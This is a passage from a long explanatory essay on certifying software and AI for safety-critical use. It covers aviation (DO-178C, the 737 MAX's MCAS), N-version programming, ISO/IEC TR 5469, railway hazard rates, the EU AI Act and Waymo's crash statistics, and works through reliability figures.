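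A second approach uses reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from a history of failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment in which the first version of a program failed on 98% of its inputs and the sixth on fewer than one in 1,000. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also make the method look better than it is, because they assume that a curve fitted to failure rates above one in 2,000 still holds at one in 10¹⁵.

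### Three programs and a vote

Engineers protect aircraft from random hardware failure by installing several computers and using the majority answer. N-version programming applies the same idea to design faults by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. If each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, although nobody had to show that any one program failed less often than once in a million runs.

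The result depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testing cannot settle whether the versions are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

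Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested programs that failed often enough for their failure rates to be measured. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program of 327 to 1,004 lines to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

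Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students handled only one of the two ways this can happen. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

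Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and did not make the method useless. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's later analysis of the same data, in which a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version. Extra versions therefore still add protection. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable as one version at the programs' average failure rate. Regulators have disagreed about how much to demand. European officials said they would not accept careful development as the only protection against a common fault that could disable all the flight controls, and in 2022 they and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were still trying to agree.

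Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to these versions. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that versions fail together too often, but they can't show that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion hours.

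### What the accident record is worth

The case for DO-178C therefore rests on its service record. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets were flying in 2021, and that in nearly 30 years nobody had blamed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service on software that was developed to the standard and failed to meet its requirements.

Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, calculates how much confidence a clean record can support. If the A320 family has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the failure rate is probably no worse than one in 100 million hours, which falls short of the target by a factor of ten. By the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to programs under test, the chance of another 100 million clean hours is about even, and the chance of another billion is about one in eleven. Expecting better odds requires some reason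 to trust the software other than its flight record.

The missing reason might be a high probability of perfection, as in the debate over Sizewell B. Rushby points out that nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect and rely on testing to limit how often it fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends on the chance that it is perfect. The chance that a Level A program contains a dangerous fault would then have to be no more than about one in a billion.

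Rushby does not believe that DO-178B achieves this. He counted one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents involving software, from which he guessed a failure rate of one in ten million hours or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, and he thought this alone might show that an imperfect program fails less than once in 1,000. The failure rate is the chance that a program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect program fails, so the standard would only have to account for a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000. These estimates are rough, but they show that aircraft can have a good record even if the standard contributes much less than the record suggests.

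He concluded that the whole approach seems to work well but that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". The industry investigates every accident and changes its designs slowly. A few experienced companies write most of the software, and FAA-approved engineers inside those companies watch the work. Companies that follow the standard also have these habits, so the safety record can't be used to separate their effects from the standard's. No regulator would allow an experiment that flew passengers on software written without the standard. Andy German used static analysis to compare code from different levels and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. In *Critical System Properties* (1993), Rushby, like Ladkin, saw no basis for assigning a reliability number to a program because of how its developers worked.

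By 2011, Rushby was worried that aircraft makers were outsourcing software to firms with no safety tradition and supervising them less closely. If the industry's safety record came mostly from the older companies' habits, new firms may not match it even if they meet the same 71 objectives.

The record also leaves out accidents like the one at Warsaw, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Rushby cites a study of 197 potentially serious faults that testers found in software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Only three were coding errors, and the rest came from the specifications.

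### The Boeing 737 MAX

Counted this way, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, do not count against the record. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is already high. Boeing added an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

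On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right, and that aircraft crashed near Ejere. Daniels and Tudor note that the software implemented its requirements correctly in both crashes.

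The mistake was in Boeing's hazard assessment. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". Manufacturers must carry out failure modes and effects analysis and draw fault trees for hazardous and catastrophic failures, but not for major ones. The "major" classification also did not require Boeing to give MCAS a second sensor.

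Boeing chose the category because it expected pilots to notice the movement at once, pull back on the control column and trim the nose up. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed makers to assume such a response, and Boeing assumed it would come within three seconds.

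Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the failed sensor. A wrong angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these. Boeing ran more simulator sessions when it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and the category did not change.

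Three airline crews faced the real failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the accident, the crew switched off the electric trim, after some delay, and landed safely. The next crew kept trimming the nose up and never switched it off. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The flight data suggest the electric trim was back on shortly before the last nose-down movement.

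The tolerable failure rate depended on the same assumption as the category. If pilots always recover, the failure is major and may happen once in 100,000 hours; otherwise it is catastrophic and may happen at most once in a billion hours. If the sensor failed as often as the major category allows, crews could fail to recover at most once in 10,000 sensor failures to keep crashes within the catastrophic limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 successful recoveries in a row, by the formula for failure-free tests used at Sizewell B. If one crew in ten failed to recover, there would be a crash every million hours, 1,000 times the allowed rate. Had the failure been classed as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would also have excluded a design that relied on one sensor.

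A probability calculation alone would not have prevented Boeing's failure with MCAS. Its analysts calculated the chance of losing one sensor while the other gave a wrong reading. They treated the two failures as independent and found the combination less likely than one in a billion, but a single wrong reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The usual safety assessment also leaves human error out of the probabilities, so it treats the crew as a safeguard that never fails. The FAA and the industry had recognised in 2002 that nobody had a good way to estimate how often crews would make mistakes.

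After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, so safety again depended on their response. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life. The MAX kept flying until the second crash. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and also included how crews would recognise and respond to a failure.

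Either kind of judgment would have been defensible if Boeing had simulated the failed sensor with all its alerts, used ordinary airline crews and recorded how many recovered. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

### Rules for machine learning

DO-178C does not forbid neural networks, but it suits them as poorly as the software half of IEC 61508 does, because no reviewer can trace a requirement to particular weights. Modified condition/decision coverage also helps little. The code that runs a network contains few decisions, so a handful of tests could exercise all of it without showing whether the network can recognise a runway.

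The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper in 2021 with guidance for machine learning that assists people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that work with people as a team. The paper keeps the aircraft's safety assessment, with its categories and limits, and the usual software assurance for the code that runs the trained model. For training, it replaces tracing requirements to code with "learning assurance". Developers define the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. They show that their data cover it, test on data not used for training, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. They also have to estimate how much worse the model could perform across the whole domain than it did in testing. DO-178C has no equivalent measurement. In November 2025 the agency issued its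 first formal proposal for AI rules, covering the same two kinds of system, and opened it for comment.

SAE International and EUROCAE, American and European standards bodies, set up a joint group in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It supplements the existing aircraft and software standards and concentrates on models that engineers train and then freeze before use. In its 2024 roadmap, which is not a rule, the FAA proposes to work within existing aviation requirements, begin with uses where failure would do little harm, and rely on industry standards. It would also treat models that keep learning in service separately from frozen ones, since a model that changes in flight is no longer the one that was tested.

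Measuring a model's error rate is practical only when the target is modest. Pai's detector of "No Entry" signs is allowed to miss about two signs in 10,000. A test programme could show with 95% confidence that it meets this target by collecting about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. If a missed sign were catastrophic, the target would be one in a billion, and showing that the detector met it would take three billion encounters. The modest target depends on a judgment about what the crew will do when the alert fails, as MCAS's hazard category did.

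For more dangerous functions, Rushby recommends an arrangement like Sizewell B's, with a simple monitor that checks the complicated system against the safety requirements and raises an alarm when the system violates them. He and Robin Bloomfield have since argued for this approach in AI systems. Developers can write the monitor as ordinary software, but it still has to check for the right things. For example, a monitor that relied on the same sensor as MCAS would have raised no alarm.

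## AI safety functions in machinery and railways

Nuclear and aviation regulators prefer to put conventional safeguards around a trained model rather than depend on it. Some makers of industrial machines want the model itself to perform the safety function, as does the warehouse owner who would replace a barrier with a camera that brakes the truck. Such a function needs a SIL, but the older standards have no method for assigning one to a learned component, and some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. The machinery report on machine learning, ISO/TR 22100-5, does not cover safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, according to the AI Standards Hub catalogue (2021).

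The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC address the use of AI in safety functions in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways. The first is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role. The table applies the six levels to a forklift:

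| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make the function's decisions | The camera's model triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make those decisions | A model checks whether the lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps engineers only during development, for a function that acts automatically | A model writes part of the braking code |
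| B2 | Helps engineers only during development, for a function that does not act automatically | A model writes code for a warning lamp |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The camera slows the truck early, so a separate scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it cannot affect the function | A model counts pallets |

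The second is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to check the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can name extra methods that cover the rest. For Class III, they cannot name methods that fill the gap. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary Class I software, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

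The class and level together determine what a developer has to do. For Class I technology, and for anything at Level D, the existing standards are enough. Class II technology at the other levels needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer assembles for the application. The developer first picks the properties that matter, such as transparency, resistance to deliberate attack or tolerance of a changing environment, and then chooses methods that show the system has them. The methods in the report include testing on data chosen to match the hazard analysis, running several different models side by side, and adding a supervising function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. For Class III technology at any level above D, the committee knew of no suitable methods.

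Training must also end before the system enters service, except at Level D. Retraining a system on the situations it meets most often can make it worse at handling rare ones.

The line between Class II and Class III is hard to apply. A technology belongs in Class II if the extra methods can achieve "the necessary risk reduction", but an assessor of the forklift camera still needs to find out whether they can. A maker who puts the camera in Class II has assumed that they can. The classification table, which the committee offered only as an example, contains no failure rate that would decide this. It does help an assessor ask better questions, because the maker has to say what role the model plays and which methods replace those that do not apply.

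Level D is the easiest level to meet, since even a Class III model is acceptable there. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a Level D system. Its AI forecasts how hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space and shows the result to the operators. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional safety logic, acts independently of the AI. The designers chose Level D partly because it lets them keep updating the models in service.

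That choice is sound for the shutdown system, because a bad forecast cannot disable it. It covers the operators less well, since they might walk into a room because the forecast showed no gas there. A usage level describes how the AI relates to one safety function, but people may come to rely on the AI for something else.

### A successor still in draft

Nobody can certify a product against TR 5469 because it sets no requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the notice for a follow-up project, explained that the general safety standards did not deal comprehensively with AI, which made it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The project is to produce ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification. ISO and the IEC use technical specifications for subjects that are not yet ready for a full international standard, but unlike a technical report, a specification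 can contain requirements.

In May 2024 the committee replaced its single draft with three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI tools that engineers use to design and verify safety functions. Developers are to apply the specification together with existing safety standards, so a braking camera would still need its SIL.

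Progress has been slow. The comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and the hydrogen researchers still described the specification as a committee draft in October.

### The forklift camera in numbers

Suppose the maker tests the camera's model on a large set of video frames and finds that it misses a person in one frame in 100. The truck can stop in time if the model sees the person in any of three successive frames, so it fails to stop only if the model misses all three. One person an hour steps out in front of the truck.

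If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one crossing an hour, the braking would fail dangerously about once in a million hours. That rate is respectable for a cheap camera and falls on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Now suppose the model detects almost everybody in every frame, but never detects the one person in 100 who wears something unusual, such as a long hooded rain cape. It still misses one frame in 100, but it misses that person in all three frames, so the braking fails once in 100 hours. That is 1,000 times too often even for SIL 1.

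| Cause of the misses | Failures with three frames to react | Failures with five frames to react |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 10 billion hours |
| One person in 1,000 never recognised, the rest independent | About 1 in 1,000 hours | About 1 in 1,000 hours |
| One person in 100 never recognised | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 100 hours |

All three cameras would get the same score on the maker's frame-by-frame test. Even the middle one, for which nine misses in ten are independent, falls short of SIL 1 by a factor of 100. A longer warning distance or a faster camera gives the model more frames, which helps greatly in the first row and hardly at all in the others. The extra frames are like the extra pumps in the reactor example. Real video is unlikely to resemble the first row because its successive frames are nearly identical.

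The maker therefore has to count whole crossings. At one crossing an hour, SIL 1 requires the model to miss at most one crossing person in 100,000. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 crossings without a miss. Fifty employees could reach that number by crossing 6,000 times each, but the test would cover only the clothes those fifty people wear and might never include the visitor in the rain cape.

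The obvious standards-style remedy is a site rule. The owner could require everyone in the aisle to wear a high-visibility vest of a kind the model detects reliably, which makes the vest part of the operational design domain. If one crossing in 1,000 is still by someone who has forgotten the vest, and the model misses one in ten of these people, the braking fails once in 10,000 hours. That is still ten times too often for SIL 1. The estimate now depends mainly on how well people follow the rule, which the owner can at least observe.

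The owner could also fit a conventional laser scanner that stops the truck for anything in its path. This would move the camera from Level A1 to Level C, and most of the proof of safety would no longer depend on the model. But the scanner would also stop the truck for stray pallets, and the camera is meant to avoid such stops by telling people from objects.

### A safety case with two claims

A manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a machine in the European Union, to show that it meets the legal requirements. For some products, an independent body must take part. In *The Need for Systematic Approaches in Risk Assessment of Safety-Critical AI-Applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025), staff from Germany's occupational safety institute, its network regulator and a Fraunhofer research institute examine this process for AI in machinery. They conclude that a model's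 dependence on data makes it harder to show compliance with established safety standards, and they consider how far safety cases could support the assessment instead.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, reaches a similar position. It finds a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend. It expects "alternative safety arguments" to close the gap, but acknowledges that engineers have not agreed on what counts as good practice for AI.

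Safety researchers in Germany have proposed what such an argument might contain, using a driverless warehouse vehicle as their example. Human forklift drivers slow down or drive on depending on where people are looking and whether they wave the truck past. To keep up with human drivers, a driverless vehicle needs a model that recognises when a person gives way to it. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave.

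The proposed safety case makes two claims about this model. The first, made with a stated confidence, is that the model detects a false signal in at most one case in N. The developer can derive N by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver or, more strictly, to add almost nothing to people's existing risk of death. If N is 1,000 and the developer accepts only a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming the claim, the formula for failure-free tests requires about 9,200 cases without a false signal.

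The second claim is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This British legal test requires people to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nobody can say in advance how many training images or which network design this requires, so the developer tracks how much each further effort improves the model and stops when the gains no longer justify the cost.

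The two claims rely mostly on evidence from different stages of the work. Training and the checks that guide it support only the second claim. The final test supports only the first, and it must use data not used in development. If the model fails and the developers retrain it, they need fresh test data, much as Littlewood would restart the count after each repair to a program. The specification and the monitoring in service support both claims.

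Under the proposal, the developer has to establish both claims, so a strong second claim cannot make up for a weak first one. The test of reasonable practicability applies only to risks below the maximum tolerable level. A traffic-sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be as good as anybody can reasonably make it, but a car that relied on it would still regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. A developer in that position has to spend more than is reasonably practicable or give up the product.

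A more tempting version of the idea is to let evidence of careful development make up for limited testing. Suppose the forklift's maker has 3,000 crossings without a miss, which supports a claim of at most one miss in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but needs to show at most one in 100,000. The conservative Bayesian method described for Sizewell B can show how much the development evidence would have to contribute to cover the remaining factor of 100. If that evidence justified 90% confidence that the model misses at most one crossing in 100,000, then after the 3,000 clean crossings the worst-case chance of a miss on the next one would be about one in 43,000. That is a little more than twice the SIL 1 limit, so the development evidence would have closed most of the gap.

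The 90% is hard to justify. Developers can measure, for instance, what share of a network's units their tests activate, but nobody has shown what share makes a model safe enough for a given use. Until somebody measures how often models built with a given set of precautions have dangerous gaps, developers cannot put a figure on the second claim to combine with the test results.

Requiring the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable can still catch problems that a numerical target would miss. A camera could meet its target while missing every person in a rain cape, because capes are rare. Photographing a few hundred people in capes and retraining the model would cost little, so a developer who had not done so could hardly claim that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Part of the burden falls on the certifier, who needs more expertise to judge such an argument than to go through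 a checklist, and who can no longer disclaim responsibility for whether the product is safe.

### Railway targets

Railway engineers already work from numerical targets. A tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency at which a railway will accept a particular dangerous event, such as the signalling system losing track of a train. Engineers divide this rate among the equipment that could cause the event. Andrew Gabler and Pravin Hiremath, writing for the Australian firm Acmena, give an example in which a rate of five events in 100 million hours is divided among 60 axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels, eight controllers, a power supply and a communication link. An equal share for each of the 70 units is about one dangerous failure in 1.4 billion hours. Engineers can then use handbooks of failure rates for electronic parts to check each unit against its share.

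Gabler and Hiremath argue that this scheme does not transfer well to AI. The handbooks cover the computer on which a model runs but not the model's mistakes. Railways rely on SIL processes for software. The European standard that sets them out, EN 50128, requires source code to be "readable, understandable and testable", which learned weights are not. Its successor, EN 50716, lists AI as not recommended. The railways' other main measure, a yearly total of deaths and injuries weighted by severity, cannot be used to judge a new system that has no record yet. Gabler and Hiremath would keep the tolerable hazard rate as the target and add a measurable indicator for the model.

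They test this on a simple automatic protection system for a quiet line. The system would use cameras to read marker boards and the position of points, and would stop the train if necessary. As an indicator, they suggest that the model should misread a marker board no more than 0.001% of the time over any third of a second. They equate this with about nine failures in ten billion hours, which would meet the strictest railway targets.

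The conversion is wrong because it divides by the number of intervals in an hour instead of multiplying. An hour contains 10,800 thirds of a second. If the model had a board to read in each of them, an error rate of 0.001% would produce a failure about every nine hours, more than 100 million times as often as the article's figure. Real trains pass boards less often. With ten boards an hour and one chance to read each, the model would fail about once in 10,000 hours, still 100,000 times too often for a target of one in a billion. The mistake shows how easily an accuracy figure can be confused with a hazard rate when nobody states how many chances to fail there are in an hour. The forklift calculation also depends on the number of crossings and on whether errors in successive frames are independent.

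The article's second example, automatic route setting, is more promising. The route setter requests a path through the tracks for each train, and the interlocking, a separate conventional system built to SIL 4, rejects any path that conflicts with another. But if an AI route setter keeps requesting unsafe paths, the interlocking might eventually accept one. Gabler and Hiremath suggest allowing the AI at most one unsafe request in 1,000 hours. About four months of testing (3,000 hours) without an unsafe request could show this with 95% confidence. If the interlocking wrongly accepted one such request in 100,000, a train would receive an unsafe route about once in 100 million hours, which is at the lenient end of the SIL 4 band.

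This multiplication is easier to defend than the one for video frames, because the interlocking checks fixed rules and does not learn from the same data as the AI. The multiplication would be wrong if the interlocking had a design flaw that the AI's requests triggered. Gabler and Hiremath describe two ways to remove the AI's safety role. The first is to add a second, SIL 2 interlocking that filters the AI's requests. The second is to add a monitor that switches the AI off after more than one refused route in a day, but switching it off returns the work to human controllers, who may not be safer.

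A needless stop can also be dangerous. A train that stops for a falsely detected obstacle may be unable to restart on a long, steep grade, or may strand passengers in a tunnel. A hazard rate for missed obstacles does not include these cases.

European railway standards bodies have decided not to relax their position on AI yet. A draft amendment to EN 50716, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, went out for comment in April 2026 and adds no technical requirements. It clarifies that the table marking AI as not recommended applies to software that runs in service, not to the tools engineers use to write or test it. It also lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving: making the training data complete enough, verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse, checking that the model has learned the right function, and dealing with deliberate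 attacks and the model's lack of causal reasoning. The drafters do not rule out machine learning permanently, but they expect that developers would have to keep all the usual techniques and add new ones for the training process and the trained software.

### What European law requires of AI in machines

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in products that need an independent conformity assessment. An annex lists the product laws concerned in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which included machinery. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, so the protection has to come from the product's own law.

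In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move machinery to Section B as part of a package to simplify the AI rules. According to techUK's *EU AI omnibus deal reached*, the European Parliament had wanted to move every product in Section A, but the member states' governments resisted. The compromise moved machinery and left medical devices and radio equipment in Section A. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes the machinery amendment as a late proposal that was contentious for a long time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

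The European Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can follow those developed under the AI Act, and their machines will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding safety requirements. Standards with this effect are called *harmonised standards*.

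The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. In Social Europe, it describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. It objects that machinery makers have two years with no AI-specific legal duties, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not contain.

The second objection is right, but the move to Section B did not create the gap. The same package postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to a forklift brake before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The risk is that the Commission's requirements will arrive late or be weaker than the Act's. The confederation also fears that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component until it excludes AI brakes. The text in force does not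 do this, since it covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any AI system whose failure would endanger people. A camera sold only to save drivers time might not meet the first test, but it would meet the second if a truck's braking depended on it.

Neither law sets a failure rate for a model. The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover areas such as risk management, the quality of training and test data, and documentation, so they belong to the standards-aligned side of the dispute. Lawmakers cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing these requirements. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. For an AI brake, the nearest guidance on functional safety is TR 5469, which contains no requirements.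 The maker has to decide how many unrecognised people to allow for in the risk assessment, and may have to defend that figure in court if one of them is hurt.

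## Self-driving cars: miles driven and engineering standards

Self-driving taxis have produced more data on outcomes than any other safety-critical use of AI. Their makers can compare their models with a public accident record, which the maker of a forklift brake cannot do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that run such cars to report their crashes. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

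### How many miles a clean record needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the formula for failure-free tests used at Sizewell B, with miles in place of demands. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

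This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If a fleet kills people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x, which is 0.2 when x is 96. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years. By the same method, a fleet that was 20% safer than people would need about five billion miles to show it.

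Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to demonstrate safety on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving to demonstrate a safe death rate before putting the cars on sale.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. The company compares the crashes it has reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers don't report about a third of them to the police.

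| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The standard interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, of which there were about 183, the interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes.

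Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an independent comparison that used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported between 2021 and 2024. They removed those on private land, those with a person driving and those that were not really crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining incident to the police. About 22% passed this test, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

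The self-driving cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, it is 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). Judging what people would report is subjective, but the two studies handle unreported crashes quite differently and both find about 80% fewer injury crashes.

Deaths are harder to judge. By August 2026 Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, and nobody considered the cars at fault, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper. NBC Bay Area reported the first, in San Francisco in January 2025. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and another car then hit the rider and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe,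 Arizona* (2025). The third happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover.

Waymo's fleet has had two deaths in 271 million miles, counting every death, whoever caused it. This is compatible with any true rate between about 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate of about 1.1, which is counted the same way. Counting only deaths that were Waymo's fault, of which there are none, would put its rate below about 1.1, but that rate would not be comparable with the human figure.

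This comparison is still slightly unfair to Waymo, because RAND's rate counts a crash between two cars once, although it involves two drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. Two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the record suggests but doesn't establish that the cars are safer in this respect. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

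### Benchmarks, routes and software updates

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare a system with people as they actually drive, but that beating them does not make it "safe". Some critics, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say the benchmark also includes old cars, so the comparison may largely show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo also compares its system in simulation with an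 attentive, sober driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The area chosen for the human benchmark can affect a safety comparison more than the cars' own performance. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the human rate from Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the dense districts where its cars operate and adds unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS team averaged police reports over the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is reasonable for cars that drive mostly downtown, but a regulator who saw only "90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco" could not tell how much of the reduction depended on the benchmark.

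Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt, which also lowers the injury figures. But this effect cannot explain much of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag comparison shows the same 82% reduction.

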